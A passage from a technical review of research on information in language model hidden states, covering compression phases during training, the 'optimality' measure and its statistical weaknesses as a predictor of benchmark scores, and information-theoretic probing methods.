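Token complexity can fall without the hidden states losing information overall. Suppose "bank" and "loan" are equally common, and "bank" always lands in cell A and "loan" in cell B, so token complexity is 1 bit. Later in training, the cell instead depends only on whether the previous word was "the" or "a", and "bank" and "loan" each follow "the" and "a" equally often. Token complexity is now zero, but the hidden states still have 1 bit of entropy because they encode the previous word instead of the current one. Something similar happened in BERT. Its token information fell, which would have looked like compression in the information plane, but its overall entropy had no clear trend.

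Conklin and colleagues also divided the entropy of the hidden states among the four label widths. They conclude that the models mainly encode local context, because labels of up to four tokens account for most of the entropy. The 1-billion-parameter model had more token information and less contextual information than the larger models.

Rare labels weaken the conclusion about local context. If a four-token sequence occurs only once in the sample, its label identifies the entire preceding text. Any effect of earlier text is then counted as information from those four tokens. The measured share of local context is therefore too high, by an amount that depends on how many sequences occur only once or a few times.

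### Do small models fail to compress?

The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models moved towards high optimality, while the 1-billion-parameter model oscillated after its initial expansion and slowly moved away. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggle to compress, and that data of a given complexity may require a model of some minimum size.

Their results for other families complicate this. SmolLM2 is a family of small models from Hugging Face. The table orders the models by training tokens per parameter, calculated from their nominal sizes.

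| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 43 | Still expanding at the end |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.3 trillion | 210 | Expands, then compresses |
| OLMo2 7B | 4 trillion | 570 | Expands, then compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Expands, then oscillates and drifts away |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Expands and compresses, but optimality stays lower |

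Pythia 1.4B compressed and Pythia 6.9B didn't, so size alone doesn't explain these results. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had too little training and that the smaller one had far less data to compress than OLMo2 1B did. The table fits a simple version of this idea, in which models expand at few tokens per parameter, then compress, and stop compressing or reverse at very many. But this pattern rests on five models from three families, and the models also differ in training data and methods. The results for each OLMo2 size also come from a single training run, so another 1B run might behave differently.

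Existing checkpoints offer a better test of whether the ratio of training tokens to parameters determines the stage a model has reached. OLMo2 1B had seen 210 tokens per parameter after about 5% of its training. If the ratio determines the stage, OLMo2 1B should have been compressing at that point, as Pythia 1.4B was. If it never compressed, the ratio can't be the whole explanation. The comparison wouldn't be exact, because developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. Pythia's was near its minimum after 300 billion tokens, whereas OLMo2 1B had most of its training ahead.

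### A measure without labels

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied checkpoints of OLMo2 and Pythia using effective rank, which measures how many directions the hidden states spread over. If p_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

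The effective rank is 2 when two directions have equal variance, and 1.38 when one of them has 90% of the variance. Li and colleagues mainly measured the last layer's hidden state at the end of each of 15,000 web texts, and found similar changes in the intermediate layers.

Effective rank fell quickly at the start of training, rose to two or three times its earlier value, and then fell again. Conklin saw the same sequence in the overall entropy of Pythia 410M. Because two quite different measures agree, the sequence is less likely to be a side effect of soft entropy.

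Li and colleagues also tested how closely the models' predictions followed the frequencies of word sequences in the training data. For each prediction, they looked up the longest preceding sequence found in that data, which was five tokens or fewer in about 89% of cases. Pythia's predictions matched the frequencies most closely late in the expansion phase, after which the match levelled off or weakened slightly. This suggests that the models learned short-range patterns during expansion and relied more on other information later. The result fits Conklin's account of growing context, although it concerns the models' outputs, not their hidden states.

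Li and colleagues found the expansion and compression phases even in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, which is evidence against a general size threshold. In OLMo2 1B, however, effective rank rose with further training. So this model looks like an exception by both measures, and its size is unlikely to be the only reason. Li and colleagues add that OLMo2 7B may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training, so whether a model appears compressed at the end can depend on when its developers stopped training it.

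Li and colleagues report a compression phase in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, but Conklin and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B was still expanding. Both can be right, because effective rank can fall while information about the token rises. Suppose "bank" and "loan" are equally likely, and their hidden states form completely overlapping round clouds in two dimensions. The effective rank is 2, and the state gives no information about the token. If the clouds move far apart along one axis, that axis gains nearly all the variance. The effective rank falls towards 1, while the mutual information rises towards 1 bit.

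Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a simple linear classifier. Gradient descent first separated the common classes, and the representation then expanded. When the rare classes began to separate, the model had no spare directions for them and reused the dominant ones, which lowered the effective rank. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when there were enough dimensions for every class, or when they replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, with squared error.

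Language models meet these conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The analysis of the linear model uses plain gradient descent without random batches, so this kind of compression doesn't require the noisy updates that Conklin and Smith claim cause compression. But the linear model is highly simplified. For example, it assumes that learning from one input never changes the output for another.

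Both groups also studied post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. In a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during training on example responses and on human preferences, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Conklin and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found little change in complexity. The Llama models and Gemma 3 contained more information about which responses people preferred after post-training, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern.

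### The line that stands for optimal compression

Conklin and colleagues treat an optimality of 1 as the limit. In the information plane, this limit is the line where complexity equals expressivity, and they describe models near it as optimally compressed. The data processing inequality justifies the limit, because a hidden state computed only from the input X can't contain more information about the output Y than about X.

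With token labels, this condition doesn't hold, because the hidden state also depends on earlier tokens. Suppose a text contains only the phrases "the river's bank" and "the student's loan", equally often, and "'s" is a separate token. At "'s", the current token is always the same, so complexity is zero. But the hidden state may depend on whether the earlier word was "river" or "student", which determines the next token. Expressivity is then 1 bit, and the model lies above the supposed limit.

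The chain rule shows when this happens:

$$I(Y;Z)-I(X;Z)=I(Y;Z\mid X)-I(X;Z\mid Y)$$

The first term on the right is the information the hidden state gives about the next token once the current token is known. The second is the information it gives about the current token once the next token is known. If the hidden state depended only on the current token, the first term would be zero and the model could never cross the line. In a language model, the hidden state also depends on earlier text, which can make the first term larger than the second.

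Bigram labels would bring the example back to the line, because the input label would include "river" or "student". But the same problem returns if the informative word is further back, so no label of fixed width guarantees the limit. The inequality holds when the label is the entire preceding text, but back-off is used to avoid that label.

Optimality can therefore rise for two reasons. A model may discard details of the current token that don't help it predict what follows, which is compression in the theory's sense. Or it may make better use of earlier text, which raises expressivity without discarding anything.

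Even where the line is a valid limit, it may be unreachable. Suppose the current and next token each have two equally likely values, and the two tokens match 90% of the time. A hidden state that records the current token exactly has a complexity of 1 bit and an expressivity of 0.53 bits. A noisier record has a higher ratio of expressivity to complexity, but no representation of the current token can exceed a ratio of 0.64. A network with an optimality of 0.6 could therefore be on the true frontier, even though it would seem well short of the limit.

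Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their line is generally looser than the true frontier. They tried to compute the frontier from 300,000 sentences. The calculation converged for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, and they report that it reached the expected endpoint, where a representation contains everything the input reveals about the output. But all the models they measured are far from that endpoint, so the shape of the frontier before it matters more. The data are also sparse, since a vocabulary of 50,000 has 2.5 billion possible pairs of neighbouring tokens and 300,000 sentences of 20 tokens contain only about 6 million pairs. Many pairs would occur only once, which makes the next token look more predictable than it is and pushes the estimated frontier towards the line.

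### Why models gather near the line

Conklin and colleagues plotted 75 fully trained models in the information plane. The models varied in complexity and expressivity with token labels, but clustered near one point close to the line with trigram labels. Conklin and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a similar structure. Some quadgram estimates crossed the line, which they attribute to noise from rare labels.

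Rare labels also move optimality towards 1. If every input label and every output label occurs exactly once, the conditional entropy for each label is the spread that soft entropy gives to a single hidden state. The average spread is the same for both sets of labels because both cover the same hidden states. Complexity and expressivity are therefore equal, so optimality is exactly 1 for any network, even an untrained one.

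Real labels are less extreme, but the preceding and following sequences come from the same text and are about equally rare, so they should add similar amounts of false information to complexity and expressivity. If the true complexity is 0.10 and the true expressivity is 0.03, optimality is 0.3. Adding 0.20 to both raises it to 0.77. This may partly explain the finding that models lie closer to the line when the labels are longer.

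Rare labels may also contribute to the clustering. Conklin and colleagues calibrate the estimator so that a single hidden state has a similar spread in every model. If most labels were rare, models with similar overall entropy would appear near the same point regardless of what they had learned. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the trigram estimates had begun to settle by 5,000 texts, but the size of the effect is unknown.

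One useful control would be to plot untrained networks with the same architectures, to see how far training moves them. Another would be to compute a shuffled-label baseline for both quantities. If the baselines are a large part of the original values, closeness to the line is weak evidence about compression. Rarity affects token labels the least, but earlier text also breaks the limit most easily for these labels.

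## Do the measures predict performance?

If these measures predicted performance, developers could use them to compare models without running a full set of benchmarks. Conklin and colleagues compute them from a single pass of ordinary web text through each model. Researchers have looked for correlations with performance among ten small transformers, 25 BERT models and 47 released language models. Each group poses a different statistical problem. Ten transformers are a very small sample, analysts can easily count the same BERT model several times, and the released models differ in many ways at once.

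### Ten transformers with different seeds

Conklin and Smith compared ten networks at the end of training on CFQ. Networks with higher bigram disentanglement scored higher on the test of new word combinations (r = 0.65, p = 0.04), as did networks with higher bigram regularity (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). The networks differed only in their random seeds, so size and training data can't explain the correlations.

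But ten networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 0.65 runs from about 0.03 to 0.91, and the interval for 0.61 includes zero. The second correlation adds little support to the first, because both measures reflect how strongly the hidden states depend on the previous token.

Conklin and Smith also had many correlations to choose from. They computed variation, regularity and disentanglement for three label sets, plus overall entropy, for a total of ten values per network. They write that for brevity they report the values with the clearest effect on performance. If ten independent measures had no relationship with performance, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be 40%. The real chance is lower because the measures are correlated with each other. For example, overall entropy hardly differed between runs, so a network with higher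 token regularity almost always had lower token variation.

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests the threshold would be 0.005, which requires a correlation of about 0.8 among ten networks. That is too strict for overlapping measures. There was also good reason to expect bigrams to matter, since the test puts familiar words in new contexts. If Conklin and Smith had chosen bigram disentanglement before looking at the results, they would have needed only one test, and p = 0.04 would not have required correction.

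The effect is small in practical terms. Accuracy averaged 7.6%, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 percentage points between runs. Given the correlation of 0.65, a network one standard deviation above average in bigram disentanglement (about 0.247 instead of 0.241) would be expected to score about 8.0%.

Conklin and Smith trained 100 networks of this size on SLOG to study the training loss, and these may provide a larger sample. With 100 networks, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.65 would be 0.52 to 0.75. SLOG tests new sentence structures instead of new word combinations, so a different label set might matter, but an analyst could choose it in advance.

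### BERT models before fine-tuning

Conklin measured 25 BERT models at the end of their general training and correlated the results with their accuracy after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. The models differ only in their initialisation. The tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes SST-2, in which a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Because Conklin measured the models before fine-tuning, learning the task can't have produced the structure that the measures detected, so the design is closer to a forecast than the CFQ comparison is.

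There are also many more possible comparisons. Conklin apologises in an appendix for "a huge volume of correlations". If a study tested four measures with three label sets on eight tasks, it would produce 96 correlations, and about five would have p < 0.05 by chance alone.

Two fine-tuned copies of the same model can end up with different accuracies, partly because they see the training examples in a different order, so researchers often fine-tune several copies of each model. If an analyst fine-tunes five copies of each of the 25 models, there are 125 accuracies but only 25 independent values of the measure, because all five copies of a model start from the same hidden states. A standard significance test on the 125 points would treat each of those 25 values as five separate pieces of evidence.

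The table shows how much this matters for two example correlations. The last column assumes that half of the variance in accuracy is random variation between copies of the same model.

| Correlation over 125 copies | p, treating all 125 as independent | p, same correlation with 25 models | Correlation and p after averaging the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | below 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.53, p = 0.007 |
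| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.32, p = 0.12 |

Replacing 125 with 25 in the formula is too pessimistic, because averaging the five accuracies for each model also changes the correlation. Averaging removes some of the random variation in accuracy but leaves its covariance with the measure unchanged, so an ordinary (Pearson) correlation gets stronger or stays the same. In this example, the weaker correlation still isn't significant, although it looked convincing when tested on 125 points.

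An alternative is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each network its own baseline so that repeated results from one network don't count as independent. Conklin used one in the study of codes that networks invent, where each of 20 training runs contributed results from 100 consecutive passes through the data. It would also suit fine-tuned copies.

### Forty-seven released models

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 models from six families, using their average score on six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions. BBH has 23 tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average human rater. MATH Level 5 contains competition problems, and MuSR requires reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as how many words to write.

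The table gives rank correlations with the average score. I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) use token labels, and optimality is I(Y;Z) divided by I(X;Z). The intervals are approximate and assume that the 47 models are independent.

| Measure | Correlation with average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, $I(X;Z)$ | −0.38 | −0.60 to −0.10 |
| Expressivity, $I(Y;Z)$ | 0.08 | −0.21 to 0.36 |
| Optimality | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.70 |
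| Preference information | 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.86 |

Chance is a much less likely explanation here than in the CFQ study. A correlation of 0.52 among 47 independent models has a p-value of about 0.0002, which would remain significant after correcting for 50 tests. Conklin and colleagues also computed complexity, expressivity and optimality on web pages from C4, so these measures didn't depend on the benchmark questions.

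If the measures and scores follow a joint normal distribution, these correlations mean that, of two models, the one with the higher optimality would have the higher average score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random. For preference information, the figure would be about 78%.

The results for complexity, expressivity and optimality are closely connected. Optimality is a ratio, so its logarithm is the logarithm of expressivity minus that of complexity. If the two logarithms vary by similar amounts and correlate with each other at about 0.6, then optimality should correlate with performance at about

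$$\frac{0.08-(-0.38)}{\sqrt{2-2(0.6)}}\approx 0.51$$

This is almost exactly the reported value. The calculation is approximate because it uses ordinary correlations instead of rank correlations, but it shows that a ratio can correlate more strongly than either of its parts. Among models with similar expressivity, the better ones tended to have less information about the current token.

Conklin and colleagues also found that in better models, the current token accounted for a smaller share of the entropy and the three tokens before it for a larger share. These findings, too, are linked, because the shares and the residual must add up to 1. When the token share falls, something else must rise, but that could have been the residual alone rather than the share for local context.

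### Size, family and training data

Models from one family usually have similar training data, architecture and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones. If all the models in a family were effectively copies, there would be only six data points, one per family, and a correlation of 0.52 would have a p-value of about 0.29. A correlation of 0.52 needs about 15 independent models to be significant, while the complexity result needs about 28 and the preference information result only seven. The 47 models are equivalent to somewhere between six and 47 independent ones.

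Differences between families can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose three models in an older family have optimalities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and average scores of 22, 20 and 18. Three models in a newer family have optimalities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and scores of 42, 40 and 38. The rank correlation over all six models is 0.54, close to the published value. But within each family, models with higher optimality have lower scores, so a developer choosing among the newer models would get the highest score from the one with the lowest optimality. Calculating the correlation separately for each family would reveal this pattern.

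Size is an obvious common cause, since larger models tend to perform better and, in OLMo2, the larger models also had less token information and more contextual information than the smallest one. Conklin and colleagues adjust for it with partial correlations, which estimate how two variables would correlate if a third, here the number of parameters S, stayed constant:

$$r_{XY\cdot S}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XS}\,r_{YS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XS}^2)(1-r_{YS}^2)}}$$

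The adjustment can make a large difference. If size correlated at 0.7 with both optimality and performance, a correlation of 0.52 between them would shrink to 0.06. Under the same assumption for preference information, its correlation of 0.76 with performance would shrink only to 0.53.

However, parameter count leaves out much of what makes models differ. Pythia 6.9B and OLMo2 7B are almost the same size, but OLMo2 was trained on about 13 times as many tokens and performs much better. After adjusting only for size, a researcher could attribute the difference in performance to the models' representations. Training compute is a better control because it depends on both parameters and tokens. It still doesn't account for data quality, which developers have changed from one generation of models to the next.

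Tokenisers are another possible confounder. A larger vocabulary divides the same sample of text among more labels, many of them rare, and rare labels push optimality towards 1. If the newer and better models also have larger vocabularies, optimality will correlate with performance even if their hidden states are no better organised. An analyst could check this by labelling every model's hidden states with the same units, such as whole words.

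### What preference information contains

Preference information had the highest correlation of all, but it is harder to interpret than the others. Conklin and colleagues computed it from 10,000 samples of Tulu, a dataset that pairs each prompt with one reply that raters preferred and one that they rejected. They labeled each hidden state as chosen or rejected, according to its reply, and computed the mutual information between states and labels. As before, this equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here between the distributions of hidden states for chosen and rejected replies. A high value means that the two distributions differ, but any consistent difference between the replies can cause this.

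Length is a simple example. Suppose every chosen reply has 300 tokens and every rejected reply has 100, and a network ignores their content, putting the first 100 tokens of each reply in cell A and all later tokens in cell B. All tokens in rejected replies are in A, while two thirds of the tokens in chosen replies are in B. Each cell holds half of all tokens, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy is 0.69 bits, so the network has 0.31 bits of "preference information" even though it only encodes token position.

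Pooling the replies also determines what the measure can detect. Suppose one prompt asks for 5 + 7 and another for 6 + 7. Raters choose "12" over "13" for the first and "13" over "12" for the second, so each number is chosen once and rejected once. If the hidden state depends only on the number in the reply, the preference information is zero. If the network instead has one state for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, the preference information is 1 bit. The measure therefore detects properties that chosen replies share across prompts, which could include length, politeness or formatting as well as correctness.

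Conklin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that the preferred replies in Tulu are often more relevant or more correct, and suggest that this may be why preference information correlates with scores on every benchmark. If so, the measure may partly reflect whether a model can recognise a correct answer, which is close to what the benchmarks test. It would then be useful as a low-compute test of ability, but the correlation wouldn't be evidence that alignment with human preferences improves mathematics or reasoning.

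On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, optimality had almost no correlation with performance (0.07), while preference information had a moderate one (0.39, p = 0.004). Conklin and colleagues conclude that compression of general text supports knowledge and reasoning, whereas following instructions depends on information that models acquire in post-training. The approximate intervals for the two correlations overlap (−0.22 to 0.35 and 0.12 to 0.61), so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the two values alone suggest. A direct test would compare the correlations, taking into account that they come from the same models.

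Post-training could produce this pattern even if preference information has no link to the skill of following instructions. Developers use post-training to improve that skill, and in the Llama and Gemma 3 families it also increased preference information. If some of the 47 models had much more post-training than others, they will tend to score higher on both preference information and IFEval. Comparing only models with similar post-training would help test this explanation. It would also help to compare each base model with its post-trained version and check whether the models that gained the most preference information also improved most on IFEval.

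An analyst can control for length by selecting pairs of replies with equal length, or by keeping only positions that occur in both replies, and then recomputing the measure. Selecting pairs in which both answers are correct would test whether preference information goes beyond correctness. If the correlation with benchmark scores stayed near 0.76 after both restrictions, length and correctness would be much less plausible explanations for it.

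### Predictors that need no labels

Analysts can also try to predict performance from the overall entropy or effective rank of the hidden states, neither of which requires labels. Analysts therefore don't have to choose between tokens, bigrams and preferences as labels, and tokenisers can't distort the measures by changing the labels. But these measures don't distinguish useful from useless variation. A network that puts "bank" and "loan" in separate cells has the same entropy as one that sorts tokens into two cells by whether their position in the text is odd or even.

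Among the ten CFQ networks, overall entropy was 0.953 with a confidence interval that rounds to ±0.000, compared with ±0.004 for bigram disentanglement. Differences that small could still correlate with accuracy, but estimation errors could easily hide them. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that some kinds of post-training raised effective rank and others lowered it. Developers use all of these methods to improve models, so neither a higher nor a lower effective rank is always better.

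A more demanding test is to compare optimality with the model's own prediction loss. The method of Conklin and colleagues needs a single pass of text through the model, which also gives the probability of each next token, and therefore the loss, with almost no extra computation. In OLMo2 7B, optimality rose as the loss on C4 levelled off, so the two are related at least during training. Optimality would add practical information if it still predicted benchmark scores among models with the same loss.

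Comparing losses across model families requires a common unit, because tokenisers split text into pieces of different lengths. A loss of 2.0 nats per token, at an average of four characters per token, is 0.50 nats per character. A loss of 1.8 nats per token, at three characters per token, is 0.60 nats per character, which is worse even though the loss per token is lower. After this conversion, a regression can include the loss, the parameter count and optimality together. If adding optimality didn't reduce the prediction error, developers would have little reason to compute it to predict performance.

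### Testing forecasts on new models

A forecast has to be tested on models that were not used to find the relationship. An analyst could use five of the six families to estimate how optimality and preference information relate to benchmark scores, predict the scores of the sixth, and repeat this for each family. Leaving out one model at a time would be a weaker test, because other models from the same family would remain in the data. The analyst would also have to fix the labels, the text and the treatment of layers beforehand, and report the error in benchmark points alongside the error of a forecast based on loss and training computation.

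*Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that the researchers measured 75 models but tested the link with performance on 47. Running the same benchmarks on the other 28 would provide new data for such a test, although models from new families would be more informative than additional models from the original six.

In the interview that Bhatia reports, Conklin calls behaviour "a bad proxy" for whether a model has learned something meaningful. Bhatia also writes that a model with better internal structure may do better in real use than a larger model with higher benchmark scores. Correlations with benchmark scores can't support that claim, because they treat those scores as the correct measure of performance. A suitable test would compare models with equal benchmark scores but different optimality on tasks written after their training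 ended. Conklin also warns in the interview that benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, and new tasks would reduce that risk.

Conklin and colleagues suggest stopping training when optimality no longer improves, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest optimality or preference information. They leave both ideas to future work. OLMo2 1B would be a good first case, because its optimality slowly declined late in training and its checkpoints are public, so anyone can run the benchmarks on them. If benchmark scores kept rising during the decline, the stopping rule would have ended training too early.

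## Checks by probes and by interventions

Correlations with benchmark scores do not show whether a network uses the structure that regularity and disentanglement measure. The hidden states for "bank" may encode that it is a noun, and a simple classifier may extract this easily, yet the network's predictions might be the same without it. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether information is present, how easily it can be extracted, and whether the network uses it. For the first two, they use probes, which are small models trained to predict a label from hidden states. For the third, they change the hidden states and observe the output.

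### A probe as an estimate of mutual information

Regularity starts from the entropy of the hidden states and subtracts what remains once the label is known. Probing arrives at the same mutual information from the other side, by starting from the labels:

$$I(L;Z)=H(L)-H(L\mid Z)$$

An analyst who works in this direction doesn't need the distribution of the hidden states, only the probability of each label given a state. The true probabilities p(l|z) are unknown, so the probe supplies its own, q(l|z). The probe's average surprise at the correct labels is its cross-entropy:

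$$H_q(L\mid Z)=H(L\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}_z\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

The divergence is never negative, so H(L) − H_q(L|Z) is a lower bound on the mutual information.

In the running example, "bank" lands in cells A and B, "loan" lands in B and C, and the true mutual information is 0.5 bits. Suppose a probe gives "bank" a probability of 90% in cell A, "loan" 90% in cell C, and each token 50% in cell B. Its cross-entropy is ½·log₂(1/0.9) + ½·1 = 0.576 bits, so the mutual information is at least 1 − 0.576 = 0.424 bits. If the probe instead gave "bank" 99% in cell B, its cross-entropy would be 1.74 bits and the bound would be −0.74 bits, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. Both probes are right 75% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the bound.

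Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used probes to estimate how much information multilingual BERT's hidden states contain about parts of speech. Parts of speech in their English text had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The hidden states therefore contained at least the difference, 3.38 bits, or 94% of the maximum. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the best-performing probe regardless of its complexity.

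The bound applies to text that the probe didn't see in training, so memorising the one hidden state of a rare label doesn't raise it. This makes probes a useful check on binned estimates, which tend to be too high when labels are rare. If a binned estimate is far above the best probe's bound, either the probe is poor or the small sample has inflated the estimate.

### The sentence contains as much information as its hidden states

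Pimentel and colleagues also proved a result that makes presence a much less interesting question. They assume that BERT never gives two tokens in different contexts exactly the same vector, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers. The hidden states then determine the sentence S, just as the sentence determines them. Processing can't add information about a label, and reversible processing can't remove any, so

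$$I(L;S)=I(L;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

The same argument applies to a network with random weights, as long as it maps different inputs to different vectors. A perfect probe for parts of speech would therefore measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, and its result would be the same for trained and untrained networks. This is the same invariance that kept mutual information constant in small deterministic classifiers.

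To see how much context contributes, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. The fastText probe had a cross-entropy of 0.39 bits for English parts of speech, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits. BERT had an advantage in five of the eleven languages tested. In the others the difference was negative or rounded to zero, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true difference can't be negative, because BERT's hidden state identifies the word and therefore its fastText vector. With limited training data, the probes extracted less information from BERT's richer representation. Context mattered more for dependency labels, which describe grammatical relations such as subject and object. BERT had an advantage in all eleven languages, but by at most 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label entropy.

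### Measuring ease of extraction

If every layer contains the same information, comparing layers means comparing how easily a probe can extract it. To address this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "bank" might always be tagged as an adverb and "loan" as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

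The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how the hidden states organise grammar. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on memorising words.

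However, random tags don't separate information in the hidden states from information in the probe. A random tag depends only on the word, so any hidden state that identifies its word already determines the tag. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. By that test it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language. Selectivity makes more sense as a measure of how much easier real tags are to learn than arbitrary ones.

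Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Imagine a sender who knows the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who knows only the hidden states. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

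$$\text{codelength}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_i\log_2 q_i\big(l_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where q_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. Suppose there are 1,000 hidden states with two equally common labels. If a probe needs ten examples to learn the labels and then costs 0.1 bits per label, the codelength is 10 + 99 = 109 bits. If it needs 500 examples to reach the same quality, the codelength is 500 + 50 = 550 bits. The two final probes have the same cross-entropy, but the codelength shows which representation made the labels easier to learn.

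On ELMo's first layer, the codelength was 96,000 bits for real parts of speech and 515,000 for random tags, or about 0.10 and 0.54 bits per token. In the layer below, where a token's vector doesn't depend on context, a standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had the longer code, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

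A second method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes unnecessary neurons. On the first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Both methods also distinguish trained from untrained networks. In a separate experiment on parts of speech, the codelength was 192,000 bits for a trained first layer and 294,000 for one with random weights, although accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

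The expected codelength per label can't fall below H(L|Z), so mutual information still limits how many bits a probe can save. But the codelength per label also depends on dataset size, because a larger dataset spreads the extra bits needed for learning over more labels. Codelengths are comparable only for the same labels and the same amount of text.

### Information for a limited predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit on the probe into the definition of information. For a class of predictors 𝒱, such as all linear classifiers, usable information is

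$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to L)=H_{\mathcal V}(L)-H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid Z),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid Z)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(l\mid z)\big]$$

H_𝒱(L) is the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in the class can reach without seeing the hidden state. If the class contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with its subject as the original text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information.

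Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. In the earlier XOR arrangement, "bank" is at (0,0) and (1,1) and "loan" is at (0,1) and (1,0). The best linear probe gives each token 50%, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer computes whether the two coordinates are equal, a linear probe on that layer's output identifies the token every time. Linearly usable information has then risen from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information has stayed at 1 bit. Usable information is a better description than the data processing inequality of what a network's layers plausibly achieve.

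Usable information can also be easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the class of predictors is simple enough, the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what a hidden state adds beyond another variable. An analyst could use it to test whether hidden states help predict whether a word is a noun when the word's frequency is already known.

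Under this definition, the analyst chooses the class of predictors. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that receives the hidden states. They built a probe modeled on an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. They trained it to recover each sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

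Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The attention probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa. It extracted far less from an untrained network. An attention head could therefore obtain most of the tree from the hidden states of these trained models. But when they examined BERT's own attention heads, none produced weights that closely resembled the trees. This doesn't rule out that BERT uses the trees, because several heads might compute them jointly.

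### Bins as a restricted probe

The direct measures of regularity and disentanglement require no probe, but they also limit what an observer can extract. Suppose a predictor receives only the cell that contains a hidden state, and can assign any label probabilities to each cell. It predicts best when it assigns each label its true probability in the cell, so its usable information is exactly the mutual information between label and cell. Soft entropy corresponds to an observer who sees only one reference direction, drawn at random with probabilities given by the hidden state's weights.

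The table shows which methods can distinguish "bank" from "loan" in three arrangements, given enough data, bins and reference directions.

| "Bank" | "Loan" | Linear probe | Bins on single coordinates | Soft entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,0) | (1,0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
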